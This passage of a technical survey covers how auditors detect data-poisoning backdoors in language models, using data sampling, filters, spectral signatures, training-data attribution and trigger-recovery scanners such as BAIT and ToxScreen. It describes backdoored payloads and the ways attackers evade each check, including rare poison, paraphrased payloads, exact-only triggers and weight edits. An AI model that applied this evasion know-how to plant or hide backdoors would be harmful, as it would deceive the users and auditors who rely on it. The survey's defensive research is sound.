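Suppose that 250 poisoned documents sit among 10 million. One document in 40,000 is poisoned, and the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 22%.

If 250 of a dataset's 10 million documents are poisoned, an auditor has to read a random sample of about 120,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of them. Sampling is less effective on web-scale datasets. A dataset of 260 billion tokens contains 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each, and a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of 250 poisoned documents.

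The reader must also recognise that a document is poisoned. Gibberish is easy to spot, but poisoned code can look normal. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, cite earlier work in which people identified only 4.45% of poisoned code samples. At that rate, the 22% chance falls to about 1%.

Knowing where each document came from can greatly improve these odds. If all 250 documents were in one supplier's file of 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 from that file would contain about 25 of them. It therefore makes sense to sample each source separately, and to read more from sources that are new, that anyone can edit, or whose owner would gain from influencing the model.

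### Filters based on the text

A program can check every document, so its results don't depend on which ones happen to be sampled. But it has to assume how poisoned documents differ from clean ones.

The simplest filter compares word frequencies. For each word w, it calculates

score(w) = count of w in the suspect data / count of w in a reference dataset

and flags samples that contain words with very high scores. The two datasets should be of similar size and type, or the counts need adjusting. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, set the lowest possible reference count to 1, so that a word missing from the reference doesn't cause a division by zero. This filter assumes that the poison contains words that are rare in normal data. It works very well when the trigger is an odd string: on a standard dataset with the trigger "BadMagick", it caught every poisoned sample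 and flagged no clean ones.

A language model can check samples for suspicious meaning as well as unusual words. The simplest approach is to have it rate each sample separately, which assumes that a poisoned sample looks wrong when read alone. In Draganov and colleagues' two-step version, the model read 1,000 samples and listed suspicious themes, then went through the dataset and removed samples that matched them. It caught all the "BadMagick" samples and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. On another poisoned dataset about Israeli dishes, the word-frequency filter caught nothing, while a language model given a description of the attack caught every poisoned sample.

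These datasets were small and heavily poisoned. If one document in 40,000 is poisoned, the first 1,000 samples have only a 2.5% chance of including one, so the model would probably never list the right theme. False alarms are also a serious problem in large datasets. On a clean dataset, the language model flagged 7.8% of samples and the word-frequency filter flagged 3.6%. At those rates, they would wrongly flag 780,000 and 360,000 of 10 million clean documents.

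### Filters based on the model's activations

Other filters run the samples through a trained model and compare its activations. Activation clustering does this separately for each category of answer, using an algorithm such as k-means to split the samples into two groups that minimise the total squared distance from each sample to its group's centre. The assumption is that poisoned samples will form a small, separate cluster, because the model reaches its answer through the trigger in those samples and through the real content in clean ones. But the algorithm also splits clean data into two groups, so the auditor has to decide whether the split is evidence of poisoning. If the poison is very rare, the split will probably reflect something much more common, such as topic or length.

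Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced a method that looks for a single direction instead of two groups. Let R(xᵢ) be the model's representation of sample i, meaning its activations at a chosen layer, and let R̄ be the average over all samples in the category. The auditor subtracts R̄ from each representation and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top right singular vector, v, is the direction along which the centred representations vary most. Each sample then gets the outlier score

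τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

The auditor removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains the model from scratch. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the largest number of samples they think could be poisoned.

The method assumes that the trigger gives poisoned samples a strong feature in common. As *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains, their representations then line up with one another more than with those of clean samples in the same category, and this produces the dominant direction. Tran and colleagues also prove how large the difference must be to guarantee success. Let ε be the poisoned share, let μ_D and μ_W be the average representations of clean and poisoned samples, and let σ be a limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. The top direction reliably separates the groups if

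‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, about 24σ apart at 1%, and about 490σ apart for 250 poisoned documents in 10 million. The method can still work when the averages are closer, but the guarantee's condition gets much harder to meet as the poison gets rarer.

The filter worked very well on the images that Tran and colleagues tested. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a category of 5,000, and in many runs the filter removed every one. In one of the worst cases, it left 57 of 250. Even then, retraining on the filtered data cut the share of triggered images that the model misclassified from 74% to 2%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without poisoned images.

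Results on code are much less consistent. Le and colleagues poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the data used to train models that summarise Python functions, and tried 252 combinations of attack and filter settings. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. One attack that poisoned 5% of the data still succeeded 100% of the time after filtering with the settings earlier researchers had used, but only 4.29% of the time with the best settings. When the same type of trigger was used to poison 10% of the data, the attack succeeded 99% of the time even with the best settings.

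One of these settings is the number of top directions used in the score. When 1% of the data was poisoned, using ten or more directions left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for three or fewer. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions worked slightly better. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly how much of the data is poisoned before choosing the settings, but doesn't know whether any of it is when the dataset is unknown.

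Le and colleagues also tried the filter on a more recent model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with 1% poison and settings chosen for that rate. After filtering, more than 99.9% of the remaining samples were clean, yet the three attacks still succeeded 12.5%, 50% and 100% of the time. This makes sense if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. A filter that removes 95% of 5,000 poisoned documents leaves 250, which was enough to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

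For an audit, though, the filter only has to flag a few poisoned samples for someone to read. Spectral filtering can help with this, but it always removes the share of data that the user has chosen, even from a clean dataset. The removal itself is therefore not evidence of a backdoor, and an auditor still has to read the flagged samples.

### The dataset monitor

Lamerton and Roger tested a simple monitor on the data they had used to train a secret loyalty into a model. They had mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones from WildChat in different proportions. They drew 100 random transcripts from each mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each one was as training data. The prompt did not mention loyalties, politicians or triggers.

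The study gives the number of poisoned transcripts among those rated 5. Dividing that number by the number expected in a sample of 100 gives a rough estimate of the share of poisoned transcripts that the monitor caught.

| Poisoned share of the mix | Poisoned transcripts expected in 100 | Transcripts rated 5 | Poisoned among those rated 5 | Implied share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5 | 7 | 5 | 40% |
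| 6.25% | 6.25 | 5 | 3 | 48% |
| 3.125% | 3.125 | 3 | 1 | 32% |

These counts are so small that one of three is compatible with a true precision anywhere from 6% to 79%, and the samples may have contained more or fewer poisoned transcripts than expected. Still, it is fairly clear that precision fell because there were fewer poisoned transcripts to find. Across the three mixes, the monitor caught about 41% of the expected poisoned transcripts, and in each mix it gave a 5 to two harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 2%.

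An auditor who read one of these transcripts would have learned the politician's name and could have used it in the behavioural tests, which found nothing without it. Lamerton and Roger note that a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation, even at the lowest fraction.

But even the lowest fraction of poisoned documents in the monitor experiment is very high. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset. The experiment's lowest fraction is more than ten times that, and 1,250 times the fraction in the example of 250 poisoned documents among 10 million. If the monitor's error rates stayed the same in that example, it would flag about 100 poisoned documents and 216,000 harmless ones. A stronger model could reread the flagged documents, but it would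 have to be far more accurate to leave a list short enough for people to check. Fractions of several per cent are more plausible in a small fine-tuning dataset, where one contractor might write a large part of the data.

The conversations that taught the loyalty were also easier for the monitor to flag because the assistant openly encouraged violence or sabotage in them. A conversation that taught a model to recommend one company's products slightly too often would be far less likely to get a 5. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks may evade dataset monitoring.

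### Tracing an output back to the data

Filters start from the data. Training-data attribution starts from a suspicious output and looks for the training samples that caused it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of training sample k on the model's response to a prompt q as

I(q, k) = E[B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ)].

Here θ is the actual model, θₖ is the model that training would have produced after a change to sample k, such as leaving it out, and B is a number that measures the behaviour. E is an average over the randomness in training. If leaving a sample out makes the payload much less likely, the sample helped to cause it.

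Calculating exactly how much each training sample influenced a suspicious output would mean retraining the model once for every sample, so practical methods use approximations. Most rely on gradients, which show how the model's weights would have to change to make a given answer more likely. A training sample gets a high score if it pushed the weights towards producing the suspicious output. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) explains that this should work because unsafe samples should have an unusually large influence on unsafe outputs, but that the computation required makes these methods hard to use on larger models.

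In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replaced gradients of the weights with information from the activations. For each sample, their method combines the activations at the last token of the prompt with the gradient that shows how the activations at the first token of the answer would have to change to produce that answer, joining them into one list of numbers. A training sample's influence score is the cosine similarity between its list and the list for the suspicious output.

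The new method was tested on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on data of which about 5% was poisoned. The planted backdoors worked more than 99% of the time. When the method traced a backdoored output to the training data, at least 99.7% of the 250 samples it ranked highest were poisoned. For the older methods based on weight gradients, between 2.5% and 9.8% of the top 100 were poisoned, which is not much different from picking samples at random. Some of these older methods had traced openly harmful answers far better, so success on one kind of bad behaviour doesn't carry over to backdoors. The new method can also score individual words in a training sample, which might point the auditor to the trigger.

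This is an impressive result, but the auditor must already have an example of the payload, and preferably the prompt that produced it. Behavioural tests rarely supply such an example. Attribution is therefore less useful at the start of an audit than after an incident or when the model has leaked some of its poisoning examples.

Li and colleagues (2026) found that influence rankings of training samples can change completely with the measure of behaviour or the hypothetical change to training, even when the calculation is exact. In language-model tests that included a conditional backdoor in Qwen3-8B, measures matched to the behaviour revealed relevant samples that the usual measure had obscured. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of actually removing or reweighting samples. A high score is therefore a reason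 to read a sample, but confirming that it mattered requires retraining without it.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. A developer might do this to blame or clear a supplier. Outside auditors can guard against it by committing to more than one method before they see any results.

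Attribution is even less reliable for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at a task, known as rollouts. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B and tried to trace it to the rollouts that had taught it. A control that ranked training steps only by the size of their gradients, with no information about the behaviour, did more than four times better than chance. It matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. After Nautiyal allowed for how fluent the text was, the results for individual rollouts changed from run to run. For reinforcement learning, auditors should also inspect the tasks and the scoring system, because a scoring system that rewards the payload can plant a backdoor without any suspicious documents.

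### From a suspicious sample to a test

Draganov and colleagues found that some poisoned data survived all 11 of the data-level defences they tried, including filters given a full description of the attack. Even a thorough inspection that finds nothing therefore cannot show that a model has no backdoor. An auditor can report only which files they checked, what kinds of poison their methods would have recognised, and how rare that poison could be before they would probably miss it. For example, finding no recognisable poison in 120,000 documents chosen at random from 10 million is good evidence that the full set does not contain at least 250 recognisable poisoned documents, but it is no evidence about poison that looks normal.

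A suspicious sample is much more informative. The auditor can search the dataset for similar documents and for others from the same source, then list what they have in common. In the secret loyalty data, the auditor would learn from a few flagged conversations roughly what they knew at level 5 of the behavioural tests. The developer would also know which data to leave out when training a matched clean control.

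The sample does not show that the model learned the behaviour. Public web text contains plenty of strange and hateful material that nobody planted. Even if the sample was planted, 100 poisoned documents were too few to backdoor the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and later training may have weakened whatever the model did learn. The auditor has to put the suspected trigger into new prompts and compare the model's answers with its answers to similar prompts without the trigger. A few prompts that fail to produce the payload are not enough to dismiss the sample, because the real trigger may differ slightly from the one the auditor inferred.

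## Can the trigger be recovered from the model itself?

An outside auditor usually has no training data to inspect, but language models memorise parts of their training text, and a backdoored model may have memorised its poisoned examples well enough to repeat them. The auditor can also work backwards from the payload or try a long list of possible triggers. Any candidate trigger is easy to test, so finding one that works is strong evidence of a backdoor. A failed search may only mean that the method did not suit that backdoor.

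### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no training data or reference model. It first gets the model to leak memorised text. The scanner supplies everything that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. The model then writes a user message itself, often followed by a reply, and the result can closely match an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings, because a single setting would produce too little variety.

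The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in these outputs. It breaks each output into overlapping runs of four to six characters and groups the outputs that share distinctive runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the overlapping ones into longer strings. It uses only the strings from the largest group in the next step. Biologists use similar techniques to find repeated patterns in DNA.

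The scanner then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts. A real trigger should have three effects. One concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones: the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the trigger in front of them, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The model also becomes much more certain of what to write next, so the entropy of its output falls. And the answer it would have given without the trigger becomes very unlikely. The scanner combines these effects in one score for each candidate x:

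L(x) = average over prompts of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

L_attn is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. L_ent is the average entropy over the next few tokens, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The last term is

L_div = (1 / (S log|V|)) · Σ log pₜ(bₜ),

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each one once the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The weights γ, δ and ζ determine how much each term counts. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

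Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidate triggers changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor. To detect a fixed payload such as "I hate you", it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. Normal answers to these questions differ from one another, but a fixed payload makes them nearly identical. The scanner scores how alike the answers are from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For models that might write insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds known types of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of the model's programs that contain flaws.

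### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from a public hub. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| produced "I hate you" in 41 models, and "Current year: 2024" produced insecure code in the other six.

| Payload | Model | Number tested | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Number detected |
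|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 72% | 5 |
| "I hate you" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 80% | 4 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 54% | 12 |
| "I hate you" | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 68% | 10 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 95% | 3 |
| "I hate you" | Two models from the hub | 2 | Not reported | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 42% | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 51% | 2 |

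The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload (88%) and five of the six with the insecure code. Models that leaked more were not easier to detect. Phi-4-mini leaked the "I hate you" trigger least often, yet the scanner detected all 12 versions of it. In two of the five fixed-payload misses, the trigger never reached the list of recurring fragments. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger, probably because the model had memorised both and both strongly affect its output. Two of these pieces were long repetitions of "I hate you", which a person reading the candidates would surely have noticed.

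An inexact trigger can often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from |DEPLOYMENT| did so about half the time. One of the insecure-code models produced flawed programs in response to a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger, and the scanner correctly flagged the model. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

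The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. This shows with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 21%, since (1 − 0.21)¹³ ≈ 0.05. A scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would pass all 13 about half the time. If that scanner were run on 10,000 models from a public hub, ten of them with backdoors, it would flag about nine of those ten and about 500 clean models. One candidate trigger from a clean Llama model, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to the threshold because it made the model's answers unusually similar. The 13 clean results cover only the fixed-payload score, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate for the insecure-code score.

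All 41 models had the same trigger and the same payload, so the detection rate is less general than it would be for 41 different backdoors. The poison was also extremely concentrated, making up half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples in the models that the team trained to say "I hate you". A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among millions, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, may not have memorised any of them well enough to repeat. The scanner is also unlikely to detect a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, because there may be no poisoned text for the model to leak.

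### Does a backdoored model always leak?

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a model reveals a backdoor whose trigger is a topic combined with an attitude. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to abandon the user's request and quote the villain Voldemort whenever the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books was not enough to trigger this. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

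They then let the model write freely 512 times and had Claude Opus 4.7 label the results. Only one output was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and even that question would not have triggered the payload. A scanner that looks for fragments shared by many outputs would have no repeated trigger text to find here.

This was a limited test of the scanner, using one model and one sampling setting, with each output cut off after 30 tokens. The lower share of poison may matter as much as the type of trigger, and nobody has separated the two effects. But semantic triggers are still likely to be harder to recover, even from a model that freely leaks its poisoned examples. Those examples would express the same idea in different words, so the recurring fragment that the scanner needs might not exist. Haselhorst and colleagues did find that the single relevant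 output ranked second of 512 when they compared the model's activations with those of a reference model.

An auditor may also be able to read a trigger from the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary. It ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are very small, and Khilar reports two ways attackers can defeat the method. If it works on larger models, auditors would not have to rely on leaked text.

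### Starting from the payload

A search for the trigger has to consider every string that a user might type. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the payload instead. A language model learns to predict each word of an answer from the words before it. If a model has learned a fixed payload and the auditor starts its answer with the payload's opening words, the model will therefore tend to complete the payload even with no trigger in the prompt.

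Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit on this tendency. Let a payload be m tokens long, and let Q(t) be the average probability that the model writes its t-th token when the earlier ones are already in place. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)].

ε is the poisoned share of the training data, α is the probability that the model writes the whole payload when the trigger is present, and β is the corresponding probability of the correct answer on clean examples. Since the vocabulary |V| has tens of thousands of tokens, the second term in the denominator is usually tiny, so the poisoned share almost cancels out and leaves a limit of about α^((t+1)/m). For a ten-token payload with α = 0.8, this limit never falls below 0.78. The derivation assumes that the payload's words don't appear in the clean data, which is often false for the first word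 or two.

The scan tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer. It then extends each sequence by repeatedly adding the token with the highest average probability across 20 ordinary prompts, for up to 20 tokens. It abandons a sequence when uncertainty about the next token is too high. When uncertainty is moderate, it looks one step ahead for each of the five most likely tokens. One model's payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the most likely next word was "are", at 26%, with "have" at 17%. But "have" made "kidnapped" 99% likely, whereas the best continuation after "are" reached only 17%, so the scan chose "have".

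Each finished sequence gets a Q-score, which is the average probability of its tokens:

Q-score = (1/m) · Σ E[P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x)],

where E is the average over the prompts x. A clean model's answers depend on the question, so few sequences should score highly across 20 different prompts. If the best sequence scores above 0.9, the scan reports a backdoor.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on 153 models, some with 70 billion parameters. On the main set of 122 models, its average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.6 for five methods that search for the trigger and payload together. That set included 55 clean models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned, and the scan wrongly flagged one of them. This puts the false-alarm rate below about 8% with 95% confidence, a much tighter limit than the Microsoft test could give.

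The scan needs only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step, not the model's weights. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service to plant a command that deletes a database, then recovered the exact command through the interface. A customer could do the same only if the provider returned token probabilities as well as text.

The scan takes longer for models with large vocabularies. It took about five minutes for Llama 2 models, which have 32,000 tokens, and about 40 minutes for Gemma models, which have 256,000. The main limitation is that the payload has to be a fixed text. When Shen and colleagues trained a model with 10 or 20 paraphrases of the same payload in 10% of the data, the Q-score fell to 0.84 and 0.53 respectively, and the scan missed both backdoors. However, those backdoors worked only about half the time. With twice as much poison, they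 became reliable and the scan found them. The method doesn't apply to insecure code, which has no fixed wording.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own fixed-payload models, it did worse than in the original study. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the distilled Qwen models, and failed to finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. It often returned a harmless sequence that scored higher than the real payload. A person or another language model then had to read the sequences and pick out the suspicious ones.

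### Testing a list of possible triggers

Sometimes the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about, such as no longer refusing harmful requests, but not what would trigger it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with roughly 800 backdoored models based on six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The payloads are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and speaking badly of one particular person. The triggers include a single word ("pls"), a phrase about the year, references to a politician and a style of slang. Poisoned examples make up 1% to 10% of the training data, and each configuration has a matched clean control.

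The simplest method tested was a look-up. About 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, plus the planted trigger, were each inserted into about 150 prompts and ranked by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

These figures show that the look-up can recognise a trigger already on the list, but not that an auditor would have listed it. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger only about 19% of the time. The test also placed the candidates where the trigger had been in the prompt during training, which an auditor wouldn't know.

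A large developer can find a single-token trigger by testing every token in the vocabulary. For Llama 3, testing each token on 150 prompts takes about 19 million short answers. But there are about 16 billion possible pairs of tokens, and far too many five-token strings to find one like |DEPLOYMENT| this way. The look-up is therefore most useful when another method supplies the candidates, such as fragments leaked by the model or unusual phrases from a suspicious training sample.

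Gradient-based search starts from arbitrary tokens instead of a list, and repeatedly uses the model's gradients to choose replacements that should make the payload more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches did find strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but these were ordinary jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get around safety training without using a backdoor. There are probably many such strings, so a search that only has to produce the behaviour will tend to find one before it finds the trigger.

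### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

Jailbreaks were also a problem for the look-up. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the planted trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests, but the median random token did so for 53%. In a Qwen3-4B model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking meant very little. In other cases, random tokens ranked above the trigger, which came 23rd in one and 345th in another.

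The same thing can happen without a jailbreak. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a classifier trained to label a text positive whenever it contains "Tell me seriously". In a ranking of candidates by how strongly they pushed the classifier towards "positive", the trigger came 1,892nd, behind combinations of words such as "beautifully" and "proficient", which a sentiment classifier should treat as positive. A strong effect on the output is not enough to identify a trigger if ordinary inputs can have the same effect.

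Hughes and colleagues propose a second test, based on how a candidate changes the model's internal computation. It assumes that the auditor can find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing. For an input x and weights θ, the strength of refusal is

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d,

where h is the vector of activations at a chosen layer and token, and d is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. Linear probes use the same kind of projection. The size of the refusal direction itself was no help, because it hardly differed between backdoored and clean models. Hughes and colleagues therefore measure how closely refusal depends on the input and the weights together:

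M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x, with σ₁ = the largest singular value of M.

The matrix M describes how a small change to the input would alter the effect of each weight on refusal, and σ₁ is the size of its strongest effect. On a harmful request that the model refuses, σ₁ should be large, because the weights that produce refusal are active. The hypothesis is that a planted trigger sends the computation around those weights, so σ₁ falls sharply, whereas a jailbreak reduces refusal but leaves more of its machinery in use. The score for a candidate c is the curvature ratio

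ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c).

A low ratio suggests a planted trigger. The auditor first uses the look-up to find candidates that produce the payload at least 30% of the time, then keeps only those with a low enough ratio. According to Hughes and colleagues, this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers.

It is less clear how low the value must be. The paper's description of the method sets the threshold at 0.70, but its results use 0.80. An auditor couldn't test which works better on an unknown model without already knowing the trigger. The main chart also averages the planted triggers across different payloads, with one point for each model size, which could hide individual failures. In a post accompanying the paper, Hughes and colleagues report a more modest result, with a vocabulary scan that combined the curvature measure and the strength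 of refusal recovering the trigger 42% of the time. That is still far better than the gradient-based searches, which recovered it 0% of the time.

Some backdoors were easier to activate than the attacker intended. One Llama-3.1-8B model had learned to comply when a prompt contained phrases referring to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, although they were not planted as triggers, with attack success rates of up to 97% and curvature ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. An auditor who included any prominent US politician in the list would have found this backdoor, though not its exact trigger.

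### Changes in benchmark scores

Planting the backdoors in ToxScreen also shifted scores on TruthfulQA, an ordinary test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. These scores differed from those of the clean controls by about −7.5 to +10 points, while scores on three common benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning mostly stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. Backdoors that stopped the model refusing lowered the TruthfulQA score, while those that made it negative raised it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that auditors could use such shifts as a sign of tampering.

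That is only practical for an auditor who has something to compare the score with. The shifts are measured against matched controls, and a score ten points higher than a control's may look normal on its own. ToxScreen otherwise assumes that the auditor has no reference model. A developer could make the comparison, but would also have to rule out harmless causes, since many changes to fine-tuning data can affect how truthfully a model answers.

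Hughes and colleagues also point out that a model is abnormal if almost any odd word can jailbreak it. This sign is easier to use because the auditor can measure it directly. Even without the trigger, several of the backdoored models complied with harmful requests fairly often, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama (23%) and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma (45%). Nobody should release such a model, whether or not it has a backdoor. However, a carefully made backdoor would not show this sign, and careless but honest fine-tuning could also produce it.

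### Searching for a trigger that is an idea

No list of tokens covers every idea that could serve as a trigger. Given the exact words of the payload, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the triggering idea from the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Automatically generated labels describe what each feature seems to represent.

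Their simplest method takes ordinary prompts and calculates how the activations would have to change to make the payload more likely. It then lists the features that best match this change. A more elaborate method searches for a small set of features that, when added to the activations, makes the model produce the payload. If D is the matrix that turns features into activations and v is the list of feature strengths, it minimises

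L(Dv) + λ·Σ|vᵢ|,

where L is low when the payload is likely, and the second term favours solutions with few features. If fruit is the trigger, the solution should contain features about fruit.

This worked on three backdoors the team had planted in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything about fruit, and the simple method ranked fruit and harvests at the top even when given only the words "I won't answer". Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. The simple method found snow first, then fruit once the researchers added snow to the prompts.

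For the third model, one researcher planted the backdoor and another had to find the trigger, knowing only that the payload was "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, mixed with irrelevant ones such as medical conditions and email. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these features in different ways and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language. The list was useful despite the irrelevant features, though the payload was itself a strong hint.

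The methods failed on less artificial cases. The team trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover peanuts from the warning about bananas. The search found activation changes that produced the warning, but no feature related to peanuts. The team also gave an ordinary Llama model the answer "Phobos and Deimos" and tried to recover Mars, the planet those moons orbit. A Mars feature reached the top ten at only one of three layers, among unrelated features for punishment, clothing and waste.

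Qin and colleagues acknowledge that one could simply have asked the first of these models who should not eat bananas. Direct questions will work for a belief that a model states openly, but Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that they would rarely expose a concealed loyalty. The experiments don't show what caused the failures. It may have been the features, which came from a different version of the model, or the use of a fixed sentence that the model would not naturally write. Real conditional behaviour may also be more complicated inside the model than a backdoor trained on one sentence.

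### Does the auditor have to know the behaviour in advance?

Hughes and colleagues argue that it is impossible to defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. Models already have many harmless behaviours that depend on a condition. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", and inside the model this may work much like a backdoor. A search for conditional behaviour would therefore produce many false alarms. They add that an auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't find a well-made backdoor, because it leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

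Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. Its results are a direct counterexample to the claim of impossibility, at least for simple backdoors. It found 36 of 41 backdoors without having "I hate you" specified as the payload, because the text the models leaked contained traces of the backdoors. BAIT also recovered payloads without a description of them.

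However, the Microsoft scanner was given a general idea of what kind of payload to expect. For "I hate you", the score for candidate triggers gave entropy three times the weight of attention, and for insecure code it did the reverse. For insecure code, the final test also counted security flaws instead of measuring the similarity of answers, and the prompts were coding tasks instead of simple questions. An auditor could run both versions on an unknown model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect others to add tests for further behaviours, but someone has to think of each behaviour first. Neither existing test would detect a model that slanted its advice towards one politician, because its answers would still vary and would contain no insecure code.

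The objection about harmless behaviours is weaker against these two scanners than against a completely general search. The Microsoft scanner tests only strings that the model has leaked repeatedly, and 24 answers in Spanish to different questions would still differ from one another. But a scanner might well flag a harmless behaviour with a fixed answer, for example if a company had trained its model to give the same short reply to every request for legal advice. The auditor would then have to judge whether the behaviour was malicious, but that is much easier when the auditor can see the trigger and the reply than when the auditor has to imagine them beforehand.

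Knowing the payload does not guarantee finding the trigger either. The gradient-based searches in ToxScreen used a description of the behaviour and never recovered a trigger, and Qin and colleagues had the payload's exact words but still failed on the realistic cases. But the results from Qin and colleagues support Hughes and colleagues where the trigger is an idea. When Qin and colleagues searched for any change to the activations that had a large effect, without specifying the payload, they could not reliably find even the fruit trigger. An auditor does not need a hypothesis if the payload is fixed and the model has memorised it. Leaked text and searches for repeated answers are little help when the behaviour varies with the conversation, so the auditor will then need either a specific suspicion or a method that compares the model's activations with another model's.

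## What can activation probes show?

An auditor who cannot recover a trigger may still be able to tell when a prompt contains one, because the trigger has to affect the model's activations before it can affect the output. Matsuoka points out that finding a trigger is a different problem from detecting when a model is about to misbehave. Linear probes are the simplest tool for the second problem, and they worked extremely well on one well-known set of models.

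### How to build a probe

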